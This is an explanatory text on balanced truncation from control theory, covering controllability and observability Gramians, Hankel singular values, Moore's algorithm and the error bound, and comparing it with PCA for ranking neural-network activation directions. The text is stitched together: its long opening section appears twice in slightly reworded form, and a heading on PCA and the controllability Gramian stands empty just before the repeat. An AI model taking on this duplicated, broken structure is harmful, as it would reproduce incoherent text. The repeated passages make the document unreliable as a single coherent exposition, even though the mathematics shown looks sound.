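# Balanced truncation for ranking the internal directions of neural networks by their contribution to the output

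## What balanced truncation measures and how it differs from variance

Balanced truncation is a method from control theory for replacing a large linear system with a smaller one that turns the same inputs into nearly the same outputs. A system here is anything with inputs, outputs and an internal state that changes over time, such as a circuit or a mechanical arm. The method scores each direction of the internal state by combining how strongly inputs excite it with how strongly it then affects the output, and deletes the directions with the lowest scores. Farhat's Stanford lecture slides, *Balanced Truncation (BT)*, apply the method to a model of the arm that positions the lens in a CD player. The full model has 120 internal variables, and the reduced versions have between 5 and 40.

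A layer of a trained neural network holds hundreds or thousands of numbers at once, and most directions in that space probably matter little to the network's output. Researchers usually rank the directions by variance, which is how much the layer's numbers move along each direction when the input changes. Balanced truncation offers a way to rank them by their contribution to the output instead. The linear theory comes first because the method's numbers come with a guarantee only in the linear setting.

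### Activations, directions and causal effects

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers, and each layer passes a list of numbers to the next. This list is the layer's activation, a vector $x$ with $n$ entries that depend on the network's input. An activation direction is a vector $v$ of length 1 in the same $n$-dimensional space, and the component of the activation along $v$ is the number $v^\top x$. Each coordinate axis is a direction, but a trained network does not necessarily store one useful quantity per coordinate, so an analysis must also consider directions that combine several coordinates.

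Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which activations vary most. Collect activations over many inputs, subtract their mean $\bar x$, and average the outer products to get the covariance matrix

$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[(x-\bar x)(x-\bar x)^\top\right].$$

The variance along a unit vector $v$ is $v^\top S v$. The first principal component is the $v$ with the largest variance, and each later component has the largest variance among directions orthogonal to the earlier ones. These components are the eigenvectors of $S$, and their eigenvalues are the variances. Keeping the top $r$ components reconstructs the activations with the smallest squared error possible with $r$ directions. This result is about reconstructing $x$ and doesn't involve the network's output.

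A causal effect is a different kind of quantity, because measuring it requires an intervention. Run the network on some input, stop at the chosen layer, and change the component along $v$ to a new value $a$ while leaving everything at right angles to $v$ alone:

$$x' = x + (a - v^\top x)\,v.$$

We then run the remaining layers from $x'$ and compare the output with the original. The component's causal effect on the output is the squared size of the difference, averaged over inputs. Ablations are interventions meant to remove the information in the component, and they differ in the choice of $a$. Zero ablation sets $a=0$, mean ablation uses the component's average over the data, and resample ablation uses its value on another random input. The advantage of resampling is that $a$ is always a value the component actually takes.

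Variance does not determine any of these effects, because later layers can multiply a high-variance component by almost zero and a low-variance component by a very large weight.

### The linear system

Control theory studies this mismatch in a setting simple enough to solve exactly. In discrete time the system is

$$x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t), \qquad y(t) = Cx(t),$$

where $u(t)$ is the input at step $t$, $y(t)$ is the output, and $x(t)$ is the state, the internal quantities that carry everything the later computation needs. The matrices $A$, $B$ and $C$ stay fixed. $B$ writes the input into the state, $A$ carries the state forward one step, and $C$ reads the output from it.

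*A Balanced Truncation Primer* (Rahn, 2001) gives a deliberately contrived example of why someone would want to shrink such a model. A pendulum has a half-full tank of fluid at its free end. The input is a torque at the pivot, and the output is the pendulum's angle. An exact state would have to include the motion of all the fluid, but only some of the sloshing affects the angle.

A useful way to see what matters is to cut time at $t=0$. All inputs before the cut influence all outputs after it, but only by way of one vector, $x(0)$. With the system at rest in the distant past,

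$$x(0) = \sum_{k\ge 0} A^k B\,u(-1-k), \qquad y(k) = CA^k x(0) \ \text{ if no further input arrives.}$$

In the MIT lecture slides *Balanced Realization*, Frazzoli (2011) stacks the past inputs into one column and the future outputs into another, and writes the map between them as an infinite matrix $H$, the Hankel operator. It factors as $H = OR$, where $R = [B\ \ AB\ \ A^2B\ \cdots]$ maps past inputs to the state and $O$, which stacks $C, CA, CA^2, \dots$, maps the state to future outputs. A direction of the state contributes to the input-output behaviour only if past inputs can move the state along it, through $R$, and that movement changes future outputs, through $O$.

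The system must be stable for the infinite sums to converge. In discrete time, this means that every eigenvalue of $A$ has absolute value below 1, so the effect of any one input decays to zero.

### The two Gramians

The controllability Gramian measures excitation:

$$P = \sum_{k\ge 0} A^k B B^\top (A^\top)^k.$$

Each term is the imprint on the state of inputs that arrived $k+1$ steps ago. Nobody has to add up the series to find $P$. Multiplying it by $A$ on the left and $A^\top$ on the right shifts every term along by one place, so the difference between the original and the shifted sum is just the opening term:

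$$P - APA^\top = BB^\top.$$

This is a discrete Lyapunov equation, sometimes called a Stein equation, and it is linear in the unknown entries of $P$. Some authors also call $P$ the reachability Gramian.

Its meaning comes from asking how much input it takes to put the system in a given state. Define the energy of an input sequence as the sum of its squared entries. Many sequences drive the system from rest to the same $x$, and Lall, in *Controllability and state transfer*, picks out the cheapest by least squares. If there are $t$ steps available and $R_t = [B\ \ AB\ \cdots\ A^{t-1}B]$, the cheapest input is $R_t^\top (R_tR_t^\top)^{-1}x$ and its energy is $x^\top (R_tR_t^\top)^{-1}x$. More time never raises the cost. In the limit of unlimited time $R_tR_t^\top$ becomes $P$, so the minimum energy is

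$$E_{\text{in}}(x) = x^\top P^{-1} x.$$

In directions where $P$ is large, a small input moves the state far. The states reachable with one unit of input energy form an ellipsoid whose long axes lie along these directions.

The observability Gramian is the mirror image:

$$Q = \sum_{k\ge 0} (A^\top)^k C^\top C A^k, \qquad Q - A^\top Q A = C^\top C.$$

Place the system in state $x$, give it no further input, and record the output until it dies out. The output at step $k$ is $CA^kx$, so the sum of its squares is

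$$E_{\text{out}}(x) = x^\top Q x.$$

The output strongly reflects directions in which $Q$ is large. Both matrices also have uses apart from balancing. Engineers use scalar summaries of $P$ to place actuators in networks, and observability-type Gramians to help choose sensors (Iskakov, 2026, *Spectral Decomposition of Discrete-Time Controllability Gramian and Its Inverse via System Eigenvalues*).

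### Why one Gramian is not enough

Rahn explains that deleting directions because they are the least observable, or because they are the least controllable, can remove ones that contribute a lot to the output. If inputs excite a barely observable direction very easily, a small input produces a huge state there, which can still make a large output. Similarly, a direction that hardly moves can contribute a lot if the output amplifies its motion.

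Multiplying each coordinate's excitation by its own visibility can also mislead, as a small circuit from Farhat shows. The state consists of a current $w_1$ and a voltage $w_2$. With suitable component values, the same input drives both, both decay at the same rate, and the output is a multiple of their difference plus a copy of the input that bypasses the state. Each coordinate looks important on its own because the input excites it and the output depends on it. But both start from rest and receive the same input, so they are always equal and their difference is always zero. The input excites only their sum, which doesn't affect the output, so the state carries nothing from the input to the output.

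In matrix form, $P$ for this circuit is a multiple of $\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$ and $Q$ is a multiple of $\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$. Every diagonal entry is positive, yet $PQ$ is zero. The coordinate-by-coordinate score misses this because it leaves out the off-diagonal entries. The circuit runs in continuous time, so integrals replace the sums, but the reasoning is the same.

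The product $PQ$ is therefore the thing to look at. The Hankel singular values of the system are

$$\sigma_i = \sqrt{\lambda_i(PQ)}, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_n,$$

where $\lambda_i$ denotes the $i$-th eigenvalue. The name comes from the Hankel operator $H$, whose nonzero singular values these are. Frazzoli's argument is short. Since $P = RR^\top$ and $Q = O^\top O$, the matrix $HH^\top$ equals $OPO^\top$, which has the same nonzero eigenvalues as $PO^\top O = PQ$. So each $\sigma_i$ is a gain from past inputs to future outputs. The largest is the greatest factor by which the size of a past input, measured as the square root of its energy, can reappear in the output after the input has stopped.

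With one state variable everything fits on a line. If $x(t+1)=ax(t)+bu(t)$ and $y(t)=cx(t)$, then

$$P = \frac{b^2}{1-a^2}, \qquad Q = \frac{c^2}{1-a^2}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{|bc|}{1-a^2}.$$

Stronger writing ($b$), stronger reading ($c$) and longer memory ($a$ closer to 1 in absolute value) all raise the value. It is zero if either $b$ or $c$ is zero.

### Moore's algorithm

Balanced truncation in this form goes back to Moore (1981), *Principal component analysis in linear systems*. Moore was addressing a weakness in Rudolf Kalman's theory of minimal systems, which removes a direction only if inputs cannot reach it at all or it has no effect on the outputs. An arbitrarily small change to the model can make such a direction very slightly controllable and observable, and the theory then keeps it. Moore proposed injecting test inputs, applying PCA to the responses, and also removing directions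 that are only very slightly controllable or observable. Doing this for controllability and observability together leads to a coordinate system in which each direction is as controllable as it is observable.

The steps below follow the numerically safer form that Farhat recommends.

1. Solve the two Lyapunov equations for $P$ and $Q$.
2. Factor each one as a matrix times its own transpose, $P = UU^\top$ and $Q = ZZ^\top$. The Cholesky factorization, a standard routine, does this.
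3. Compute the singular value decomposition $U^\top Z = W\Sigma V^\top$. The diagonal entries of $\Sigma$ are the Hankel singular values in decreasing order.
4. Form the change of coordinates $T = \Sigma^{-1/2}V^\top Z^\top$, whose inverse is $T^{-1} = UW\Sigma^{-1/2}$.
5. Rewrite the system in the new coordinates $z = Tx$. The matrices become $TAT^{-1}$, $TB$ and $CT^{-1}$. Keep the first $r$ coordinates of $z$ and delete the rows and columns that belong to the others.

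Step 4 does what it should, as substitution confirms. The controllability Gramian in the new coordinates is

$$TPT^\top = \Sigma^{-1/2}V^\top (Z^\top U)(U^\top Z)V\Sigma^{-1/2} = \Sigma^{-1/2}\,\Sigma^2\,\Sigma^{-1/2} = \Sigma,$$

and the observability Gramian, which transforms as $T^{-\top}QT^{-1}$, also comes out as $\Sigma$. This is the sense of "balanced". The two Gramians start as two ellipsoids that may point in quite different directions, and after the transformation they are one ellipsoid with its axes along the coordinates. Reaching the unit state on axis $i$ now costs energy $1/\sigma_i$, and releasing it yields output energy $\sigma_i$. The ratio of energy out to energy in is $\sigma_i^2$.

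Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, derive the same $T$ by factoring only $Q$, as $R^\top R$, and diagonalizing $RPR^\top$. (Their $R$ is a square root of $Q$ and is unrelated to the factor of the Hankel operator above.) The two derivations are mathematically equivalent, but formulas that invert a factor of a Gramian lose numerical accuracy when some directions are nearly unreachable or nearly unobservable, which is when someone would want to truncate. The number of operations needed to solve a Lyapunov equation exactly grows with $n^3$, and Farhat puts the practical limit at around 100,000 state variables.

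PCA uses the same vector to measure a component and to give the direction along which it lies in the activation. Balancing generally uses two different vectors, because $T$ is usually not a rotation. Row $i$ of $T$ is the read direction $r_i$, which measures the component as $r_i^\top x$. Column $i$ of $T^{-1}$ is the write direction $w_i$, along which the component lies. The state is the sum of the pieces $w_i\,(r_i^\top x)$. Keeping only some pieces is an oblique projection, which measures with one set of vectors and reconstructs with another.

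### The error bound and its conditions

Sorting directions by a plausible score is easy. What made balanced truncation a standard tool is a bound on the damage, which Enns and Glover each derived in 1984 for continuous time. Pontes Duff and Kürschner (2019), in *Numerical computation and new output bounds for time-limited balanced truncation*, state the discrete-time version. Let $y$ be the output of the full system and $y_r$ the output of the system with $r$ coordinates kept. Then for every input $u$ of finite energy

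$$\|y - y_r\| \le 2\,(\sigma_{r+1} + \sigma_{r+2} + \dots + \sigma_n)\,\|u\|,$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ is the square root of the energy. The worst-case error is at most twice the sum of the discarded values. It is also at least $\sigma_{r+1}$, and Frazzoli points out that no reduced model with $r$ states can get below that figure. Balanced truncation is not always the best model of its size, though. Glover found a construction that attains the lower limit exactly when the Hankel norm measures the error, which counts only the output that remains after the input stops.

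For the one-variable system, the error bound is nearly tight when the system has a long memory and twice the true error when it has none. With $a=0.9$ and $b=c=1$, the Hankel singular value is $1/0.19 \approx 5.26$, so the bound is about 10.5. Deleting the only state makes the reduced output always zero, and the true worst-case error is 10 because the system amplifies a long constant input tenfold. With $a=0$ instead, the bound is 2 and the true error is 1.

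The inequality depends on several conditions. The system must be linear, so that doubling an input doubles its effect. It must also be stable and start from rest, and the matrices $A$, $B$ and $C$ must stay the same over time. The cut must fall at a gap, with $\sigma_r$ strictly greater than $\sigma_{r+1}$, a condition that Stanford University's *Hankel Operators and Model Reduction* (2001) states before its proof. The Gramians must cover the infinite horizon. Sums over a finite stretch of time still give sensible rankings, but Rahn warns that they do not lead to this bound, and Pontes Duff and Kürschner had to derive a different one for that case. The Gramians must also be exact. *Quality of Approximate Balanced Truncation* (2024) points out that, strictly speaking, the bound does not apply to any reduced system built from approximate Gramians, which most large-scale uses of the method rely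 on.

A neural network violates the linearity condition, and both matrices have to be estimated from data, so the guarantee does not apply. The ranking can still be used as a hypothesis to test. The guarantee also concerns the worst input, whereas ablation experiments usually measure an average over inputs, and worst-case and average effects can rank directions differently even in a linear system.

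### PCA sees the controllability Gramian only

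## What balanced truncation measures and how it differs from variance

Balanced truncation is a method from control theory for replacing a large linear system with a smaller one that produces nearly the same outputs from the same inputs. A system here is anything with inputs, outputs and an internal state that changes over time, such as a circuit or a mechanical arm. The method scores each direction of that internal state by combining how strongly inputs excite it with how strongly it then affects the output, and deletes the directions with the lowest scores. Farhat's Stanford lecture slides, *Balanced Truncation (BT)*, apply the method to a model of the arm that positions the lens in a CD player. The full model has 120 internal variables, and the reduced versions have between 5 and 40.

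A related problem arises in trained neural networks, where a layer holds hundreds or thousands of numbers at once and many directions in the space of those numbers may matter little to the network's output. A common way to sort the directions is by variance, or how much the layer's numbers move along each direction when the input changes. Balanced truncation offers a way to sort them by how much they contribute to the output instead. This section starts with the linear theory because its measures of contribution come with a guarantee.

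### Activations, directions and causal effects

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers, and each layer passes a list of numbers to the next. This list is the layer's activation, a vector $x$ with $n$ entries that depends on the input. An activation direction is a vector $v$ of length 1 in the same $n$-dimensional space, and the component of the activation along $v$ is the number $v^\top x$. Each coordinate axis is a direction, but training does not necessarily give each coordinate its own useful quantity, so an analysis also has to consider directions that combine several coordinates.

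Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which activations vary most. Collect activations over many inputs, subtract their mean $\bar x$, and average the outer products to get the covariance matrix

$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[(x-\bar x)(x-\bar x)^\top\right].$$

The variance along a unit vector $v$ is $v^\top S v$. The first principal component is the $v$ that makes this largest, and each later one maximises it among unit vectors at right angles to all the earlier ones. These vectors are the eigenvectors of $S$, and their eigenvalues are the variances along them. Keeping the top $r$ of them reconstructs the centred activations with the least squared error that any $r$ directions can achieve. This optimality concerns only the reconstruction of $x$ and does not take the network's output into account.

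A causal effect is a different kind of quantity, because measuring it requires an intervention. Run the network on some input, stop at the chosen layer, and change the component along $v$ to a new value $a$ while leaving everything at right angles to $v$ alone:

$$x' = x + (a - v^\top x)\,v.$$

We then run the remaining layers from $x'$ and compare the output with the original. The component's causal effect on the output is the squared size of the difference, averaged over inputs. Ablations are interventions meant to remove the information in the component, and they differ in their choice of $a$. Zero ablation sets $a=0$, mean ablation uses the component's average over the data, and resample ablation uses its value on another, randomly drawn input. The advantage of resampling is that $a$ is always a value the component actually takes.

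Variance does not determine any of these effects, because later layers can multiply a high-variance component by almost zero or a low-variance component by a very large weight.

### The linear system

Control theory studies this mismatch in a setting simple enough to solve exactly. In discrete time the system is

$$x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t), \qquad y(t) = Cx(t),$$

where $u(t)$ is the input at step $t$, $y(t)$ is the output, and $x(t)$ is the state, the internal quantities that carry everything the later computation needs. The matrices $A$, $B$ and $C$ stay fixed. $B$ writes the input into the state, $A$ carries the state forward one step, and $C$ reads the output from it.

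Rahn (2001), in *A Balanced Truncation Primer*, gives an admittedly contrived example of why someone would want to shrink such a model. A pendulum has a partly filled tank of fluid at its free end. The input is a torque at the pivot and the output is the pendulum's angle. An exact state would have to include the motion of all the fluid, but the model only needs to predict the angle, and a much smaller one might do that just as well.

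A useful way to see what matters is to cut time at $t=0$. All inputs before the cut influence the outputs after it, but only by way of one vector, $x(0)$. With the system at rest in the distant past,

$$x(0) = \sum_{k\ge 0} A^k B\,u(-1-k), \qquad y(k) = CA^k x(0) \ \text{ if no further input arrives.}$$

In the MIT lecture slides *Balanced Realization*, Frazzoli (2011) stacks past inputs into one column and future outputs into another, and writes the map between them as an infinite matrix $H$, the Hankel operator. This matrix factors as $H = OR$, where $R = [B\ \ AB\ \ A^2B\ \cdots]$ maps past inputs to the state and $O$, which stacks $C, CA, CA^2, \dots$, maps the state to future outputs. A direction of the state matters to the input-output behaviour only if past inputs can reach it through $R$ and it can affect future outputs through $O$.

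The system must be stable for the infinite sums to converge. In discrete time, this means every eigenvalue of $A$ has absolute value below 1, so the effect of any one input shrinks toward zero over time.

### The two Gramians

The controllability Gramian measures excitation:

$$P = \sum_{k\ge 0} A^k B B^\top (A^\top)^k.$$

Each term is the imprint on the state of inputs that arrived $k+1$ steps ago. Nobody has to add up the series to find $P$. Multiplying it by $A$ on the left and $A^\top$ on the right shifts every term along by one place, so the difference between the original and the shifted sum is just the opening term:

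$$P - APA^\top = BB^\top.$$

This is a discrete Lyapunov equation, also called a Stein equation, and it is linear in the unknown entries of $P$. The matrix $P$ is sometimes called the "reachability Gramian".

Its meaning comes from asking how much input it takes to put the system in a given state. Define the energy of an input sequence as the sum of its squared entries. Many sequences drive the system from rest to the same $x$, and Lall, in *Controllability and state transfer*, picks out the cheapest by least squares. If there are $t$ steps available and $R_t = [B\ \ AB\ \cdots\ A^{t-1}B]$, the cheapest input is $R_t^\top (R_tR_t^\top)^{-1}x$ and its energy is $x^\top (R_tR_t^\top)^{-1}x$. More time never raises the cost. In the limit of unlimited time $R_tR_t^\top$ becomes $P$, so the minimum energy is

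$$E_{\text{in}}(x) = x^\top P^{-1} x.$$

A small input moves the state far along directions in which $P$ is large. The states reachable with one unit of input energy form an ellipsoid whose long axes lie along these directions.

The observability Gramian is the mirror image:

$$Q = \sum_{k\ge 0} (A^\top)^k C^\top C A^k, \qquad Q - A^\top Q A = C^\top C.$$

Place the system in state $x$, give it no further input, and record the output until it dies out. The output at step $k$ is $CA^kx$, so the sum of its squares is

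$$E_{\text{out}}(x) = x^\top Q x.$$

The output strongly reveals directions in which $Q$ is large. Both matrices are also useful outside balancing. Iskakov (2026) notes in *Spectral Decomposition of Discrete-Time Controllability Gramian and Its Inverse via System Eigenvalues* that engineers use scalar summaries of $P$ to place actuators and observability-type Gramians to help choose sensors.

### Why one Gramian is not enough

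Rahn explains that choosing which directions to delete based on observability alone, or controllability alone, can remove ones that matter to the output. If inputs excite a barely observable direction very easily, a small input produces a very large state there, which can still produce a sizeable output. Likewise, a direction that hardly moves can matter if the output strongly amplifies its motion.

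Multiplying each coordinate's excitation by its own visibility is not a safe repair either, as a small circuit from Farhat shows. The state consists of a current $w_1$ and a voltage $w_2$. With suitable component values, the same input drives both, both decay at the same rate, and the output is proportional to their difference, plus a copy of the input that bypasses the state. Each looks important on its own because the input excites it and the output depends on it. But both start from rest, so they are always equal and their difference is always zero. The input excites only their sum, which does not affect the output, so no signal passes from input to output through the state.

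In matrix form, $P$ for this circuit is a multiple of $\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$ and $Q$ is a multiple of $\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$. Both matrices have positive diagonal entries, but their product $PQ$ is zero. The coordinate-by-coordinate score doesn't reflect this because it leaves out the off-diagonal entries. (The circuit runs in continuous time, so integrals replace the sums, but the reasoning is the same.)

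The product $PQ$ is therefore the thing to look at. The Hankel singular values of the system are

$$\sigma_i = \sqrt{\lambda_i(PQ)}, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_n,$$

where $\lambda_i$ denotes the $i$-th eigenvalue. The name comes from the Hankel operator $H$, whose singular values these are. Frazzoli's argument is short. Since $P = RR^\top$ and $Q = O^\top O$, the matrix $HH^\top$ equals $OPO^\top$, which has the same nonzero eigenvalues as $PO^\top O = PQ$. So each $\sigma_i$ is a gain from past inputs to future outputs. The largest is the greatest factor by which the size of a past input, measured as the square root of its energy, can reappear in the output after the input has stopped.

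With one state variable the formulas fit on a line. If $x(t+1)=ax(t)+bu(t)$ and $y(t)=cx(t)$, then

$$P = \frac{b^2}{1-a^2}, \qquad Q = \frac{c^2}{1-a^2}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{|bc|}{1-a^2}.$$

The value increases with stronger writing ($b$), stronger reading ($c$) and longer memory ($|a|$ closer to 1), and it is zero if either $b$ or $c$ is zero.

### Moore's algorithm

Balanced truncation goes back to Moore (1981), *Principal component analysis in linear systems*, which addressed a weakness in Rudolf Kalman's theory of minimal systems. Kalman's theory removes only directions that inputs cannot reach at all or that outputs cannot reveal at all. An arbitrarily small change to the model can make such a direction very slightly reachable and observable, and the theory then keeps it. Moore proposed injecting test inputs, applying PCA to the responses, and treating the very weak directions as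 candidates for removal. Doing this for controllability and observability together leads to a coordinate system in which each direction is as controllable as it is observable.

The steps below follow the numerically safer form that Farhat recommends.

1. Solve the two Lyapunov equations for $P$ and $Q$.
2. Factor each one as a matrix times its own transpose, $P = UU^\top$ and $Q = ZZ^\top$. The Cholesky factorization, a standard routine, does this.
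3. Compute the singular value decomposition $U^\top Z = W\Sigma V^\top$. The diagonal entries of $\Sigma$ are the Hankel singular values in decreasing order.
4. Form the change of coordinates $T = \Sigma^{-1/2}V^\top Z^\top$, whose inverse is $T^{-1} = UW\Sigma^{-1/2}$.
5. Rewrite the system in the new coordinates $z = Tx$. The matrices become $TAT^{-1}$, $TB$ and $CT^{-1}$. Keep the first $r$ coordinates of $z$ and delete the rows and columns that belong to the others.

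Substitution confirms that step 4 does what it should. The controllability Gramian in the new coordinates is

$$TPT^\top = \Sigma^{-1/2}V^\top (Z^\top U)(U^\top Z)V\Sigma^{-1/2} = \Sigma^{-1/2}\,\Sigma^2\,\Sigma^{-1/2} = \Sigma,$$

and the observability Gramian, which transforms as $T^{-\top}QT^{-1}$, also comes out as $\Sigma$. This is the sense of "balanced". The two Gramians start as two ellipsoids that may point in quite different directions, and after the transformation they are one ellipsoid with its axes along the coordinates. Reaching the unit state on axis $i$ now costs energy $1/\sigma_i$, and releasing it yields output energy $\sigma_i$. The ratio of energy out to energy in is $\sigma_i^2$.

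Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese derive an equivalent transformation in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control* by factoring only $Q$ and then diagonalizing a single symmetric matrix. Formulas that invert a factor of a Gramian lose numerical accuracy when some directions are nearly unreachable or nearly unobservable, which are the cases where one would want to truncate. The number of operations needed to solve a Lyapunov equation grows with $n^3$, and Farhat puts the practical limit at around 100,000 state variables.

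PCA uses the same vector to measure a component of the activation and to give the direction along which it lies. In balancing, $T$ is usually not a rotation, so these are two different vectors, which matters for any later experiment. Row $i$ of $T$ is the read direction $r_i$, which measures the component as $r_i^\top x$. Column $i$ of $T^{-1}$ is the write direction $w_i$, along which the component lies. The state $x$ is the sum of the pieces $w_i\,(r_i^\top x)$. Keeping only some pieces is an oblique projection, which measures with one set of vectors and reconstructs with another.

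### The error bound and its conditions

Sorting directions by a plausible score is easy. Balanced truncation adds a bound on the damage, which Enns and Glover each derived in 1984 for continuous time. Pontes Duff and Kürschner (2019), in *Numerical computation and new output bounds for time-limited balanced truncation*, state the discrete-time version. Let $y$ be the output of the full system and $y_r$ the output of the system with $r$ coordinates kept. Then for every input $u$ of finite energy

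$$\|y - y_r\| \le 2\,(\sigma_{r+1} + \sigma_{r+2} + \dots + \sigma_n)\,\|u\|,$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ is the square root of the energy. The worst-case error is at most twice the sum of the discarded values. It is also at least $\sigma_{r+1}$, and Frazzoli points out that no reduced model with $r$ states can get below that figure. Balanced truncation is not always the best model of its size, though. Glover found a construction that attains the lower limit exactly, provided the error measure counts only the output that remains after the input stops.

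For the one-variable system, the bound is nearly tight when the system's memory is long and twice the true error when it has no memory. Take $a=0.9$ and $b=c=1$, and delete the only state, so that the reduced output is always zero. The Hankel singular value is $1/0.19 \approx 5.26$, which gives a bound of about 10.5. The worst-case input is a long constant one, which the system amplifies by a factor that approaches 10, so the true error is 10. With $a=0$, the true error is 1 and the bound is 2.

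The inequality assumes that the system is linear, so that doubling an input doubles its effect, and that it is stable and starts from rest. The matrices $A$, $B$ and $C$ must not change over time. The cut must fall at a gap, where $\sigma_r$ is strictly greater than $\sigma_{r+1}$; Stanford University's *Hankel Operators and Model Reduction* (2001) makes this assumption before deriving the bound. The Gramians must cover the infinite horizon. Rahn warns that sums over a finite stretch of time do not lead to this bound, and Pontes Duff and Kürschner derive a different one for that case. The Gramians must also be exact; *Quality of Approximate Balanced Truncation* (2024) notes that, strictly speaking, the existing bound does not apply to any reduced system built from approximate Gramians.

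A neural network is not linear, and both matrices have to be estimated from data, so the guarantee no longer applies. The ranking can still be used as a hypothesis to test. The guarantee also concerns the worst input, whereas an ablation experiment usually reports an average over inputs, and these two measures can rank directions differently even in a linear system.

### What PCA leaves out

Feed the linear system white noise, meaning random inputs that are independent from step to step, with mean zero and the identity as their covariance. Lall (2011), in *Gaussian Stochastic Processes*, follows the covariance $S(t)$ of the state. The fresh input is independent of the current state, so their contributions add:

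$$S(t+1) = A\,S(t)\,A^\top + BB^\top.$$

In a stable system, $S(t)$ converges to a limit $S$ that satisfies $S - ASA^\top = BB^\top$. This is the Lyapunov equation for the controllability Gramian $P$, and it has only one solution, so $S = P$.

PCA on the states of such a system therefore returns the eigenvectors of $P$. Changing $C$ does not change the states, so PCA gives the same ranking even though the effect of each direction on the output may have changed completely. Farhat derives the same identity from the response to a single impulse instead of noise, and uses the engineering name for PCA, proper orthogonal decomposition (POD). Because POD does not use $Q$, it can delete states that the output depends on.

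PCA ranks the directions correctly if $Q$ is a multiple of the identity, meaning that the output is equally sensitive to every direction. The eigenvalues of $PQ$ are then those of $P$ times a constant, so PCA and balanced truncation give the same ranking. Using variance to measure importance amounts to assuming that the output is roughly equally sensitive to every direction.

The observability Gramian $Q$ can also be read as a covariance. If white noise $v$ drives the transposed (or adjoint) system $z(t+1) = A^\top z(t) + C^\top v(t)$, the covariance of $z$ settles at $Q$. A variant called balanced POD relies on this symmetry. *Uncovering Extreme Event Mechanisms for Prediction and Control with Sensitivity-Balanced Projections* (2026) describes the method as collecting snapshots of the state in a matrix $X$ and of the adjoint system in a matrix $Y$, then taking the singular value decomposition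 of $Y^\top X$. This avoids computing either Gramian in full. The method still relies on linear dynamics and impulse responses, and the identity $S=P$ relies on white noise, which real text and images do not resemble.

### Three directions in reverse order

Balanced truncation and variance can rank directions in opposite orders. A small example has three uncorrelated directions, each read by its own output, and no memory, so $A=0$, $P=BB^\top$ and $Q=C^\top C$. The matrix $B$ is diagonal with entries 10, 1 and 0.1, and $C$ is diagonal with entries 0.01, 1 and 20. The variances are then 100, 1 and 0.01, and the squared sensitivities are 0.0001, 1 and 400. Both Gramians are diagonal, so each Hankel singular value is the square root of a variance times a squared sensitivity, which gives 0.1, 1 and 2.

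| Direction | Variance | Squared sensitivity | Share of variance | Hankel singular value | Share of output variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loud | 100 | 0.0001 | 99.0% | 0.1 | 0.2% |
| Middle | 1 | 1 | 0.99% | 1 | 20% |
| Quiet | 0.01 | 400 | 0.01% | 2 | 80% |

PCA ranks the loud direction first because it has 99% of the variance, but keeping only that direction would remove 99.8% of the output's variance. The Hankel singular values rank the directions in the opposite order, and ablation gives the same ranking as they do. Mean ablation of one direction changes the output by the direction's sensitivity times its deviation from the mean, so the average squared change is the variance times the squared sensitivity, or $\sigma_i^2$. This is 0.01 for the loud direction, 1 for the middle one and 4 for the quiet one. Resample ablation doubles all three figures because the replacement value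 also varies, but the order stays the same.

The PCA ranking also depends on units. Store the quiet coordinate in units a thousand times smaller, so that its values are a thousand times larger, and divide the weight that reads it by a thousand. The outputs do not change. But the variance of that coordinate is now 10,000 and PCA gives it 99% of the total. Its squared sensitivity has fallen to 0.0004, the product is still 4, and the Hankel singular value is still 2. This holds for every invertible change of coordinates $z = Tx$, since

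$$PQ \;\to\; (TPT^\top)(T^{-\top}QT^{-1}) = T\,(PQ)\,T^{-1},$$

which has the same eigenvalues as $PQ$. The eigenvalues of $P$ alone survive rotations but not rescaling. Dividing every coordinate by its standard deviation before running PCA, a common precaution, does not help here. All three variances become 1 and PCA has no ranking left to offer.

The ranking in the example depends on each direction being read by its own output. If a single output instead adds the three readings together, $y = 0.01x_1 + x_2 + 20x_3$, then $Q$ has rank one, $PQ$ has a single nonzero eigenvalue, $0.01 + 1 + 4 = 5.01$, and the system has one nonzero Hankel singular value, about 2.24. Balancing then returns one combined component rather than ranking the loud, middle and quiet directions against each other. Its read direction is proportional to $(0.01, 1, 20)$ and its write direction to $(1, 1, 0.2)$, so the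 quiet coordinate has the largest weight in the read direction and the smallest in the write direction. Ablating the three original directions one at a time would still give average squared output changes of 0.01, 1 and 4.

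## Treating a network as a system with inputs, states and outputs

To apply balanced truncation to a trained network, the analyst has to choose what counts as the input, the state and the output, which the linear theory takes as given. Different choices give different rankings.

Neuroscientists have faced an easier version of this problem, and Kao and Hennequin (2019) review their use of Gramians on models of brain circuits in *Neuroscience out of control*. In these models, the state is the vector of the neurons' firing rates, $A$ holds the connections between neurons, $B$ the input synapses and $C$ the readout. In one example, balanced truncation reduces a 200-neuron network to 8 dimensions with almost the same response to time-varying inputs. They also describe recordings from two visual areas of the macaque brain, V1 and V2, in which a small subspace of V1 activity predicted V2 activity.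 Other V1 dimensions had a fair amount of variance but little influence on V2.

Kao and Hennequin warn that each Gramian has several definitions, which agree in a linear system, and that nonlinear extensions will probably not capture all of them. In a linear system, for example, the matrix $P$ is both the covariance of the state under white noise and the inverse of the matrix that gives the minimum input energy needed to reach each state. In a neural network, these two definitions can give different matrices, so a researcher has to decide which one to use.

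### The state

A state must contain everything the later computation depends on. In a plain feedforward network, each layer receives only the previous layer's activation, so the activation of any single hidden layer can serve as the state.

Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, are harder to treat this way. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector per token, called the residual stream. Each layer adds to these vectors in two steps. Attention moves information between token positions, and then a small feedforward network (an MLP) processes each position separately. The complete state after a layer therefore consists of all the tokens' vectors. For 128 tokens with 4,096 entries each, the state has 524,288 numbers, and its covariance matrix has about 275 billion entries.

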